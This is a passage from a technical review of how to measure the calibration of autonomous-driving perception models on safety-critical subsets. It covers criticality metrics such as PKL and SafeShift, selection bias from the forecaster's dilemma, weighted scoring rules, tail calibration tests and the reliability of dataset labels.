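where $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the vehicle's position at a later time and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \log (p/q)$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$. PKL is zero if the detections are perfect.

Philion and colleagues measure an object's importance by removing it from the labelled objects and computing the PKL. Suppose the planner gives a 90% probability to waiting before a crossing and 10% to being on it. If removing a pedestrian lowers the probability of waiting to 20%, the divergence is 1.15. If removing a parked car lowers it to 85%, the divergence is 0.01. They found that the most important object in a scene was not always the closest.

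Philion and colleagues surveyed people on pairs of error-filled detections that PKL and the standard nuScenes score ranked in opposite order, asking which errors were more dangerous. Of the 730 answers, 79% matched PKL's ranking, although comments suggested that some respondents had not fully understood the task.

The measure depends on the planner and its assumptions. One assumption is that other road users do not react to the vehicle during the four seconds. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that the planner also has no destination, so at a junction it may have no basis for choosing between left and right. PKL also depends heavily on the vehicle's speed. In the same paper, one detector had a PKL of 0.13 when the vehicle was standing still and 1.35 when it was moving slowly, although its average precision was almost the same.

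An object can also be dangerous without changing the plan. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes false alarms close to the vehicle that sharply changed the planner's costs but hardly changed its behaviour or the PKL. Removing objects one at a time can also make every object in a group appear unimportant. If two pedestrians cross side by side, the vehicle stops for either of them, so removing just one barely changes the plan.

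In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared PKL with object criticality on cars in nuScenes. They combined criticality-weighted precision and recall into one score per scene. Across 894 scenes, the correlation between this score and PKL was only 0.21, or 0.32 when computed on ranks. When they deleted correct detections near the vehicle and kept only scenes with at most four cars, the correlation rose to about 0.6.

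In one scene with the vehicle turning right at a junction, the two measures ranked two detectors in opposite order. When the researchers deleted the correct detection of the nearest car from one detector's output, that detector's PKL improved from 3.67 to 3.31. An evaluator relying on PKL alone would have concluded that missing this car was an advantage.

Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both measures, partly because PKL does not distinguish missed objects from false alarms. Their correlations compare scores for scenes, not rankings of objects, so they do not show how much two subsets would overlap. The researchers also had no record of which errors would have led to a crash, so they could not determine which measure is right.

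### Pedestrians and cyclists

Most criticality measures come from encounters between vehicles, whose direction can change only gradually. The best known, time to collision, is the distance divided by the closing speed. For a pedestrian standing at the kerb, it shows no danger until the person steps out.

Gamerdinger and colleagues designed a rule for vulnerable road users to address this problem. They draw the area a pedestrian could reach within the prediction time at 2.8 metres per second, a fast walk. This area is roughly a circle, shifted slightly forwards because turning around takes time. The pedestrian is critical if it overlaps the area the vehicle could occupy. Pedestrians on the road ahead are also critical if they are within twice the vehicle's braking distance, with a minimum of 6 metres so that the zone still exists when the vehicle is stopped.

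They tested the rule on simulated traffic from DeepAccident, a dataset built around crashes. Of the pedestrians the rule marked as critical, 96% were labeled critical, but it identified only 45% of all pedestrians labeled critical. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules, had the best combined score among the older measures, and its corresponding figures were 61% and 28%. For time to collision, they were 99% and 3%.

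The labels limit what this comparison can show. Gamerdinger and colleagues derived them partly from older criticality measures and partly from the areas that road users could reach. The new rule closely resembles the second method, which may explain part of the rule's advantage. Even so, if a rule misses more than half of the critical pedestrians, a calibration subset built with it would leave those pedestrians out.

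### Whole scenes

An evaluator can also select complete scenes, including all their missed objects and false alarms. This again dilutes the subset, because even a dangerous junction contains many parked cars and distant pedestrians that matter little to safety.

In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) score about 170,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each road user gets points for its own motion, such as speed and hard braking, and for encounters with others, such as a short time to collision. Near misses that someone prevented would score low this way, so the researchers also simulate an inattentive driver by moving one road user along its lane at constant speed while everyone else stays on their recorded paths. They keep the higher of the recorded and simulated scores. The scene score is a weighted sum of the road users' scores, adjusted for the number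 of road users.

The 20% of scenes with the highest scores became the test set. The task was to predict where road users would go, not to detect them, and the researchers did not measure calibration. For one model, MTR, collisions per predicted path rose from 0.044 on ordinary scenes to 0.100 on the test scenes, while average position error rose only from 0.72 to 0.74 metres.

Collisions also rose because the held-out scenes are tighter. Even the recorded paths collided more often there by the same count (0.017 compared with 0.005). The models had also trained only on lower-scoring scenes, so the test combines the effects of danger and unfamiliarity. For an existing model, it is simpler to measure calibration on the high-scoring part of an ordinary test set, without retraining. The score also uses the recorded future of each scene, so selecting scenes by score is close to selecting them by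 outcome.

A dangerous encounter between two other cars can give a scene a high SafeShift score even if it does not concern the automated vehicle. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescored scenes from the vehicle's point of view and held out the top 15% as a split called EgoSafeShift. Averaged over five models, the collision rate was 26% higher on the held-out scenes and the error in the final position 11% higher.

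The same 45,000 scenes also have two other splits, one for scenes with many irrelevant road users and one for unusual road layouts. On the unusual layouts, the final position error rose by 13% but the collision rate fell by 5%. Only 9% of the scenes in either the EgoSafeShift test set or the road-layout test set were in both. For two random selections of 15% of the scenes, that share would be about 8%, so dangerous scenes and unusual layouts were almost unrelated here.

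### Critical, difficult, rare and unfamiliar

These results separate properties that people easily confuse. Each example below has one of them but not the others:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An error could lead to harm | A pedestrian on a crossing 10 metres ahead in good light |
| Difficult | The model often makes errors | A tiny figure in a crowd on a distant pavement |
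| Rare | Few cases occur on the road | A parked fire engine across the street, of a type well covered in training |
| Unfamiliar | The training data contain nothing like it | A now common car model, launched after the training data were recorded, parked across the street |

Safety-critical objects are often easier to detect than others because they are close. Feifel and colleagues found that detectors missed about 4 to 5% of foreground pedestrians and 9 to 12% of background pedestrians. Ceccarelli and Montecchi also found that detectors generally scored higher when objects were weighted by criticality. Testing on a set of hard cases therefore does not replace testing on a safety-critical subset.

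Difficulty also differs from miscalibration, because a detector can be calibrated on distant figures it often gets wrong and overconfident about nearby pedestrians it usually gets right.

### Thresholds and weights

Any of these scores can define a subset through a threshold, such as a required deceleration of at least 4 m/s². The subset is easy to interpret, but small errors can change which cases near the threshold it includes. The 190-pixel rule, for example, counts a pedestrian of 191 pixels as foreground but not one of 189, a difference of about 20 centimetres in distance. Small errors in the labelled boxes can therefore move pedestrians in or out of the subset.

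Ceccarelli and Montecchi use weights instead. Missing an object with a criticality of 0.9 costs nine times as much as missing one with 0.1. The same weights could go into a calibration measure, for example a weighted signed gap:

$$\mathrm{SG}_\kappa = \frac{\sum_i \kappa_i\,(c_i - y_i)}{\sum_i \kappa_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of detection $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. This removes the sharp edge, but a large number of detections with small weights can still hide the critical ones. Take the earlier example of 200 critical detections with a gap of +0.30 and 9,800 ordinary ones with a gap of −0.01. If the critical detections have a weight of 0.9 and the ordinary ones 0.05, the weighted gap is only +0.07.

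That figure also depends on an arbitrary scale. Ceccarelli and Montecchi state that their scores are not probabilities, so squaring the scores, which keeps the objects in the same order, would give equally defensible weights. With squared weights, the gap in the example is +0.26. A threshold anywhere between the two groups gives +0.30 on both scales. For calibration, a threshold on a physical quantity such as required deceleration seems better, provided that the evaluator checks whether the result holds at a few other thresholds.

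## Which ways of choosing a subset bias the result?

A subset of dangerous cases can give a misleading calibration figure if the rule for choosing them depends on what turned out to be true, such as whether a pedestrian was really there or whether the model made a mistake. Forecasting has the same problem, because the public tends to judge forecasters only after a storm or a financial crisis.

### The forecaster's dilemma

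If forecasts are scored only when a disaster occurs, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster, because false alarms are never counted. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with a variance of 1/3 and noise with a variance of 2/3.

The perfect forecaster in the simulation knows the predictable part and forecasts exactly that. The unconditional forecaster knows nothing about individual cases and always forecasts the overall mean, which is zero. The extremist knows the predictable part but deliberately adds 2.5 to it. Their mean absolute errors were:

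| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, but two thirds of that is unpredictable noise. The perfect forecasts for them therefore average only about 0.7, while the extremist's average about 3.2, which is closer to 2.1. The extremist also did best on these outcomes when the forecasts were full probability distributions. The reversal disappears when there is little noise, because a perfect forecaster then predicts the extremes too.

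Lerch and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that scored best over all quarters scored worse than a simple baseline on the most extreme tenth of them. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter. A tenth of the period is only about ten quarters, so chance may have contributed.

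### Selecting by what was really there

Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 frames a 30% probability of containing a pedestrian, and 300 of them do. The detector is perfectly calibrated. If an evaluator keeps only the 300 frames with a pedestrian, the mean confidence is still 0.30 but the observed frequency is 1, so the detector looks underconfident by 0.70. On the 700 frames without a pedestrian, it looks overconfident by 0.30.

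The size of this bias depends on how well the detector separates the two kinds of frame. For a calibrated model with confidences $c$, the mean confidence on frames with a pedestrian is

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid \text{pedestrian}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c^2]}{\mathbb{E}[c]}$$

because a frame with confidence $c$ contains a pedestrian with probability $c$. If half the frames have a confidence of 0.95 and half 0.05, the result is 0.905, and the detector looks underconfident by about 0.10. Only a detector that is always certain and always right would show no gap.

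Tichy (2023) gives an everyday example in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. A supermarket forecasts the average daily sales of each product. On any day, the forecast for every product that sold nothing was too high, since no forecast can be below zero, but this is no reason to lower the forecasts.

A milder preference for one outcome also causes bias. If the evaluator keeps all 300 frames with a pedestrian and one in nine of the others, 79% of the remaining frames contain a pedestrian, and the calibrated prediction of 30% looks far too low. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) shows this in simulations of a medical risk model that was perfectly calibrated by construction. The model seemed to predict too little risk when positive cases were more likely to be selected, and too much when negative cases were.

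Weighting the cases recovered the true calibration curve in both simulations. In the pedestrian example, the evaluator would count each of the remaining empty frames nine times. Weighting works only if the evaluator knows the selection rates and none of them is zero, so it cannot correct the bias in a subset that contains no empty frames.

Distance estimates have the same problem. Suppose the true distances of pedestrians follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres, and a camera model estimates them with a correctly stated standard deviation of 6 metres. For pedestrians whose true distance is 10 metres, the estimates average 17.2 metres. The mean squared normalised residual is 2.1 instead of 1, so the stated uncertainty seems too small. If the model's correctly stated standard deviation is 1 metre instead, the estimates average 10.2 metres and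 the mean squared normalised residual is 1.03. Selecting by true distance therefore causes little bias when the estimates are accurate, and selecting by estimated distance avoids the bias.

### Crashes, near misses and the model's own errors

Taking safety-critical cases from crash records can make a calibrated detector look underconfident. Suppose a detector gives each of 10,000 frames a 5% probability of a pedestrian in the lane, and the vehicle does not brake at 5%. If the detector is calibrated, 500 of the frames contain a pedestrian. Some of those 500 lead to a crash, and none of the other 9,500 do. Every frame in the crash records therefore contains a pedestrian, but the detector's confidence in each is only 5%, so it looks underconfident by 95 percentage points.

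If 1,500 of the frames had contained a pedestrian, the detector would have been badly miscalibrated, but the crash records would show the same gap. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator has to examine all the frames that got 5%, including those where nothing happened. Crashes can still suggest which conditions to examine.

Near misses have the same weakness because they also require a real road user. High SafeShift scores do too, since they depend on each scene's recorded future.

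The extreme case is a subset that contains only the model's errors. Accuracy on this subset is zero by construction, so even a calibrated model looks overconfident by an amount equal to its mean confidence on the subset. The expected tail loss also selects by error, because it uses only the largest residuals, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the value that a calibrated model would reach.

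The bias is less obvious when the evaluator selects whole scenes in which the detector made at least one mistake. Suppose every scene has five detections, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.90, and errors are independent. About 41% of scenes contain an error, and only 76% of the detections in those scenes are correct. The detector therefore looks overconfident by 0.14 even though it is calibrated.

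Testing a new model on an older model's errors still biases the result. Suppose the older model labelled a thousand frames "no pedestrian". Its errors are the frames that did contain one. A new model that correctly gives each of the thousand frames a 30% chance of containing a pedestrian would again look underconfident by 0.70 on those errors.

### Calibration relative to an information set

Whether a rule causes this bias depends on what information it uses. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, define calibration relative to an information set $\mathcal{G}$, the information on which a forecast may depend. For a yes-or-no outcome $Y$, a confidence $c$ is calibrated relative to $\mathcal{G}$ if

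$$c = P(Y = 1 \mid \mathcal{G})$$

Forecasters with different knowledge can therefore all be calibrated. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) classes both the perfect and the unconditional forecaster as ideal, relative to what each one knows. The extremist forecaster has the same knowledge as the perfect forecaster but uses it poorly.

If the information in $\mathcal{G}$ is enough to decide whether a case belongs to subset $g$, a model that is calibrated relative to $\mathcal{G}$ has no signed gap there, apart from chance:

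$$\mathbb{E}[\,c - Y \mid g\,] = 0$$

To see why, we can sort the cases into groups that share the same information. In each group, the frequency of "yes" equals $c$. A rule that uses only this information keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the frequency in each group it keeps is still $c$. A rule that uses the outcome splits the groups, for example by keeping every "yes" and dropping every "no".

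Ordinary calibration is the special case where $\mathcal{G}$ contains only the confidence. It rules out a signed gap only on subsets selected by confidence, so a gap can remain on dark images. That gap is a flaw in the model because darkness can be detected from the image.

For a camera detector, the consequences are:

| Membership depends on | Examples | Meaning of a gap in presence probabilities |
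|---|---|---|
| The model's input or output | Dark images, predicted position, confidence | The model is miscalibrated on these cases |
| The outcome | Frames with a pedestrian, crashes, the model's errors | A perfect model could show the same gap |
| Facts the model could not see | Distance measured by lidar (a laser scanner) | The probabilities are wrong for these cases, but the model may have had no way to know |

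The classification depends on which output the evaluator is testing. For example, lidar distance is a hidden fact if that output is the probability that an object is a pedestrian, but it is the outcome if that output is the camera's distance estimate.

### Facts the model could not see

Suppose a camera detector gives 1,000 indistinct shapes a 10% probability of being a pedestrian, and 100 of them are. Lidar shows that 200 of the shapes are within 15 metres. Of those, 60 (30%) are pedestrians, compared with 40 (5%) of the 800 farther shapes.

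If the images contain no clue to the distance, 10% is the best probability any camera model could give. Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, analyses cases like this, where the forecaster and the examiner have different information. A forecast can be calibrated relative to one set of information and miscalibrated relative to the other. Tsyplakov argues that an examiner should judge a forecaster's rationality only on information the forecaster had.

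That is a fair standard for the model but not for the vehicle. The planner receives a 10% probability of a person for each of the 200 near shapes, but 60 of them (30%) are people. A safety assessment has to include this gap, whatever its cause.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the images contain no clue, more training on them won't help, but adding lidar to the model's input could. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that more information never makes the best possible forecast worse. In the example, the best achievable Brier score improves from 0.090 to 0.080 when the model can use the lidar distance.

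To test whether the images contain a clue, the evaluator can train a second network to tell near shapes from far ones using the images alone. If it succeeds on new images, the detector could have used the same clue. If it fails, the clue may still exist, since the second network may have been too weak to find it.

*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) defines a stricter standard that a vehicle with several sensors could meet. A cross-calibrated forecaster remains calibrated when the examiner also knows the other forecasters' predictions. For example, a camera detector that met this standard would still be calibrated after the evaluator sorted the cases by the lidar detector's output.

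Many criticality rules use facts that a camera detector does not receive, such as the vehicle's speed and planned route. If a human drove during the recording, selecting frames by speed can partly select them by whether a pedestrian is present, because people slow down when they see one. Slow frames may therefore contain more pedestrians than one would predict from the image alone, and fast frames may contain fewer.

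### Selecting by input or forecast

The simplest way to avoid this bias is to choose the subset by something known before the outcome. Tichy recommends grouping cases by predicted value and comparing each group's average prediction with its average outcome. To test a pedestrian detector at night, an evaluator would keep every dark frame that shows a crossing, whether or not a pedestrian is present.

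Studying rare outcomes therefore requires many labels. If 1% of these frames contain a pedestrian, the evaluator has to label about 100 frames to find each one. Sampling more of the frames with a high predicted probability reduces the labeling and causes no bias within a confidence level, because the prediction is known before the frames are labeled.

Missed pedestrians still need a separate measure, the share of labelled critical pedestrians that the detector found. Calculating it means selecting pedestrians by outcome, but this is harmless because the share is not meant to match the detector's confidence.

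Park and colleagues' object-level calibration error is more problematic because it ignores false alarms. Raising the confidence of every "pedestrian" box, correct or not, can therefore improve a detector's result.

### Weighted proper scoring rules

Giving dangerous outcomes more weight in an ordinary score creates the same incentive. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score is proper, but Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If the true probability of a pedestrian is $p$, and the weights are $w_1$ for frames with a pedestrian and $w_0$ for frames without one, the best probability to state is

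$$\frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)}$$

If the true probability of a pedestrian is 30% and frames with a pedestrian get nine times the weight of empty frames, a detector scores best by outputting 79%. If empty frames get no weight, it scores best by always outputting 100%.

Weighted proper scoring rules avoid this for quantities such as distance or required braking. One of them builds on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole predicted distribution with the value that occurred. Let $F(z)$ be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and let $y$ be the actual outcome. The threshold-weighted version is

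$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[\,y \le z\,]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

For each value of $z$, the squared term is a Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most $z$?". The weight depends on $z$, not on the outcome. An evaluator interested in hard braking could set $w(z)$ to 1 above 4 m/s² and to 0 below. Frames that needed no braking would still count, because predicting hard braking there would worsen the model's score.

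In the simulation, with the weight on values above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. Lower scores are better, so the forecasters were back in the correct order, although the first two scored nearly the same.

In further simulations by Lerch and colleagues, these scores did not consistently identify the better of two forecasts more often than unweighted scores did. When only 100 cases were available and the threshold was so high that few or no outcomes exceeded it, they tended to favour the worse forecast, which gave extremes too little probability. In a safety evaluation, such a result would reward a model for underestimating a danger that happened to be absent from the test data.

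Weather forecasters are debating how to test models on record-breaking events. An earlier global assessment used such events to test AI weather models and concluded that they are structurally limited in predicting unprecedented conditions. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes this and argues that it is fairer to test whether a forecast gave the record a meaningful probability, even if its average was lower. Record-breaking days are selected by outcome, so the average of even a perfect forecast would usually fall short on them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead used a threshold-weighted score and found that AI models had greater potential accuracy on records than physics-based models.

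### Tail calibration

A weighted score still mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. Allen, Koh and colleagues (*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, 2025) therefore propose testing the calibration of extreme predictions directly, by checking separately how often outcomes exceed a high threshold $t$ and by how much.

The occurrence ratio compares the number of outcomes above the threshold with the number that the forecasts implied:

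$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\,y_i > t\,]}{\sum_i \bigl(1 - F_i(t)\bigr)}$$

Suppose a model predicts how hard the vehicle will have to brake in each of 10,000 situations, and the predicted probability of needing more than 4 m/s² averages 2%. The expected number of such cases is then 200. If 300 occur, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.5, and the model underestimates how often hard braking is needed.

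The severity test uses only the cases above the threshold. For each of them, it computes where the outcome fell within the part of the predicted distribution that lies above $t$:

$$u_i = \frac{F_i(y_i) - F_i(t)}{1 - F_i(t)}$$

If the predicted tails are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the braking example, about 150 of the 300 values should be above 0.5. If 240 are, hard braking is more severe than the model predicts.

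The severity test selects by outcome but avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it applies the same condition to the forecast. It compares outcomes above the threshold with the model's predicted distribution for outcomes above the threshold, so a perfect forecaster passes. However, a model that halves the probability of every extreme value also passes because the shape of its tail is still right, so the occurrence ratio is needed to detect that error.

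Allen and colleagues applied both tests to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections of the same weather model, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which can give large values more probability. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, and both versions seemed well calibrated overall. But the logistic version's tails were much too light, and it clearly failed both tests at 10 and 15 millimetres of rain.

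The extreme value version did much better, although it did not pass every test. At 10 millimetres the severity test gave a p-value of 0.01, and at 15 millimetres the occurrence test gave 0.04. Both tests assume independent cases, but neighbouring stations often get the same rain, so the p-values are probably too small.

Tail calibration is also an average over cases, so errors can cancel. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) points out that passing both tests at a threshold does not establish calibration for cases with particular features. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the tests within groups defined by known variables, which means measuring on subsets. The tests also require a quantity whose large values are the dangerous ones, so they do not apply to the yes-or-no question of whether a pedestrian is present.

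### Training for tail calibration

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to train models to make calibrated forecasts of extremes. They forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations and defined extremes as speeds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%. They used a linear model, a neural network that outputs a distribution, and a generative network that outputs samples. None was reliably calibrated for extremes when trained in the ordinary way on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

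They then added one of three terms to the training loss: a penalty for overall miscalibration, a penalty for tail miscalibration, or the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table gives the change in tail miscalibration, followed by the change in overall miscalibration, on later test data. Negative numbers are improvements, and the figures for the networks compare averages over 100 training runs:

| Added term | Linear model | Neural network | Generative network |
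|---|---|---|---|
| Overall miscalibration | +10% / −17% | +59% / −41% | −33% / −15% |
| Tail miscalibration | −65% / +187% | −2% / +16% | −57% / +42% |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | −45% / +14% | −49% / −10% | −49% / −1% |

Improving overall calibration made the neural network's tail calibration much worse. Penalising tail miscalibration improved the linear model's tail calibration but nearly tripled its overall miscalibration, which was small to begin with. In absolute terms, the tail improved by more than overall calibration worsened. The weighted score gave the most consistent results. All these results are for one penalty strength, and the same strength is not comparable across the three terms.

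Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising only errors in severity. The severity values became more even, but every other measure became much worse, because training no longer penalised errors in the frequency of extremes.

In one study, 100 ordinarily trained neural networks differed only in the randomness of training. They had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated for extreme winds and others were severely miscalibrated. If perception networks vary in the same way, an evaluator has to repeat the measurement after every retraining, even when the overall figures have not changed.

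## How reliable are the labels that define the subset?

Measuring calibration on a subset requires two kinds of label. An object label records what is really there, such as a pedestrian and the box around them, and determines whether a detection counts as correct. A membership label determines whether a case belongs to the subset. It can be a tag such as "night" or a computed value such as the required deceleration.

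Errors in object labels change the measured accuracy within the subset. Suppose a detector reports 100 pedestrians near the vehicle's path, each with a confidence of 0.90, and 90 of them are real. If the annotators missed 9 of those 90, the measured precision is 0.81, and a calibrated detector looks overconfident by 0.09. Errors in the labels that determine subset membership put ordinary cases into the subset and leave critical ones out, which usually makes a real calibration problem look smaller.

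### What driving datasets record

To judge how critical an object is, an evaluator needs to know its distance, its speed and ideally its intentions, as well as the vehicle's speed, its planned path and the state of the road. Public datasets provide some of this information.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected 100,000 videos from drivers in the United States for *BDD100K* and labelled one frame of each. Every labelled frame has tags for weather, scene type and time of day, and every object has flags for whether it is partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) notes that the tags have no severity levels, so "rainy" covers both drizzle and a downpour. The bounding boxes are two-dimensional, so an evaluator has to estimate distance from box height, which makes a child seem farther away than an adult at the same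 distance.

The dataset described in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to providing the information needed to judge criticality. Its three-dimensional boxes, drawn twice per second, give distances directly, and successive boxes give speeds. It also contains the vehicle's own speed, acceleration and steering angle, and "baseline routes", the paths an automated vehicle should take if there were no obstacles. Annotators described each 20-second scene in a few words, for example mentioning a jaywalker and rain. Searching these descriptions for "jaywalker" finds the scenes where an annotator mentioned one, but probably misses some scenes that contain one. According to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the companion dataset nuImages also distinguishes children from adults and marks wheelchairs.

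The Waymo Open Dataset has three-dimensional boxes with tracking numbers, so an evaluator can follow an object over time. It also has two difficulty levels, which don't measure danger and, according to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), can depend on both the annotators and statistics about the object. *WOD-E2E* (2025) introduces a newer Waymo dataset that assigns each driving segment to one of 11 scenario types. This dataset includes the vehicle's speed and acceleration and, outside the test set, its path over the next five seconds.

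The driver's recorded path is a poor substitute for the planned one. If the driver swerved around a pedestrian, the recorded path runs past the pedestrian, and a rule based on it may class that pedestrian as not safety-critical. The baseline routes in nuScenes avoid this problem. None of these datasets records what a pedestrian intended to do. A pedestrian's later movements can suggest intent, but using them to define the subset comes close to selecting by outcome.

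People who are completely hidden usually have no label. In nuScenes, annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes this as a general limit of labels made from the vehicle's own sensors. A child behind a parked van therefore has no label until the vehicle's sensors can detect them, although a careful driver would already slow down. Drones can record what is behind parked vehicles, but trees and bridges block their view. Test pedestrians can carry satellite positioning equipment in a backpack, but this changes how they appear to the sensors.

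How a dataset's makers chose its scenes can also affect measured calibration. Caesar and colleagues picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes by hand, including ones with jaywalkers and other potentially dangerous situations. This partly selects scenes by outcome, so a detector calibrated in everyday traffic could look underconfident about pedestrians in those scenes. Yu and colleagues labelled the frame at the tenth second of every video, whatever it showed.

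Some datasets lack certain conditions entirely. Caesar and colleagues found neither night nor rain in KITTI and Cityscapes. Other datasets may fill such gaps. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted more than 600 real-world driving datasets published since 2012, but found no common way of recording attributes such as night or rare weather that would let researchers search the datasets.

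### The effect of membership errors

Let $\pi$ be the share of tagged cases that are really critical. If the wrongly tagged cases resemble other ordinary ones, the measured signed gap is

$$\mathrm{SG}_{\text{measured}} = \pi\,\mathrm{SG}_{\text{critical}} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{SG}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The earlier detector has a gap of +0.30 on critical detections and −0.01 on ordinary ones. If 40% of the detections tagged as critical are really ordinary, the measured gap is 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.176.

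The share of wrong tags can easily be this high when critical cases are rare. The earlier example had 200 critical detections among 10,000. A tagger that correctly tags 90% of the critical detections and wrongly tags only 5% of the ordinary ones would tag 180 critical and 490 ordinary detections. Only 27% of the tagged cases would be critical, and the measured gap would be 0.07.

An evaluator can estimate $\pi$ by checking a random sample of tagged cases by hand, then solve the equation for the critical gap. With $\pi = 0.6$, a measured gap of 0.176 gives a critical gap of 0.30. The correction fails if the tagger also misses critical cases that differ from the ones it finds.

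Suppose half of the 200 critical detections are easy to recognise as critical and have a gap of +0.10, and the other half are hard to recognise and have a gap of +0.50. A tagger finds 90 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones, and also tags 80 ordinary detections. The measured gap is now 0.116, and the correction raises it to 0.20, still below the true gap of 0.30.

The 80 critical detections without a tag have the largest average gap, +0.45. They are in the complement, where 9,720 ordinary detections outnumber them, so the complement's gap is −0.006 and the problem doesn't show. To find them, someone has to check untagged cases too, and a random sample of 500 untagged cases would contain about four.

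This pattern is plausible because the same conditions can cause errors in both the tagger and the detector. Fog that hides a pedestrian can also be hard to recognise as fog. The errors are even more closely linked when the tags come from a detector's output. If the rule is "a pedestrian detected within 20 metres", the subset excludes every pedestrian the detector missed.

Wrongly tagged cases do not always cast doubt on a finding of miscalibration. If the tagger uses only the image, a model that is calibrated given everything in the image will show no gap on the tagged cases, apart from chance, however bad the tags are. A clear gap is then still evidence of miscalibration, provided the object labels are right, but a small gap is weak evidence of good calibration. A clear gap is no longer reliable evidence if annotators watch a whole video and tag it as dangerous because somebody stepped into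 the road at the end, since the tag then depends on information that isn't in the image.

### Measured errors in object labels

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* relabelled four datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Experts then searched images for visible objects that the original labels lacked, and estimated that 11.1% of the objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% of those in KITTI had no label. The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the original annotators had marked as "don't care", so it overstates the number of mistakes.

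Many of the objects missing from the original labels are small. The new labels added 57.4% to KITTI's original object count, but only 2.4% when the researchers counted just clear cases at least 40 pixels high. In Cityscapes, the figure fell from 8.4% to 3.6%. Among these larger objects in KITTI, badly placed boxes were more common than missing ones, at 5.5%. A pedestrian 40 pixels high in a Cityscapes image is about 100 metres away, so even the figures for larger objects include distant pedestrians. For pedestrians of all sizes, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports 384 label errors in 1,497 KITTI images.

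Changing the labels can greatly change the results of an evaluation. On KITTI, the average precision of Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29% with the original labels to 39% with the new ones, probably in part because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects. YOLOv8-L, trained on the original labels, fell from 75% to 27%. These scores measure accuracy, but turning a false alarm into a correct detection also changes the ECE and the signed gap.

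A model's suggestions can also bias labels. Hoss and colleagues note that people often label data with the help of algorithms. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, suggesting a class raised the share of annotators who chose it by about 7 percentage points on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and by 17 points for kitchen objects in COCO, but not on KITTI. If the suggestions come from the detector under test, annotators' tendency to accept them would make some of its errors count as correct, and an overconfident detector would look better calibrated.

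### Disagreement about tags

Raters agree less on tags that require more judgement. *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.93 for whether a stop sign was present and 0.69 for traffic density, but 0.33 for visibility at junctions. Visibility matters for safety, but an evaluator who built a subset from one person's visibility tags might get a quite different result with another person's.

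Danger is also hard to label. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people judged situations in which an automatic emergency brake might intervene. Their agreement was only moderate, probably partly because they saw a replay of moving boxes from above, without camera images.

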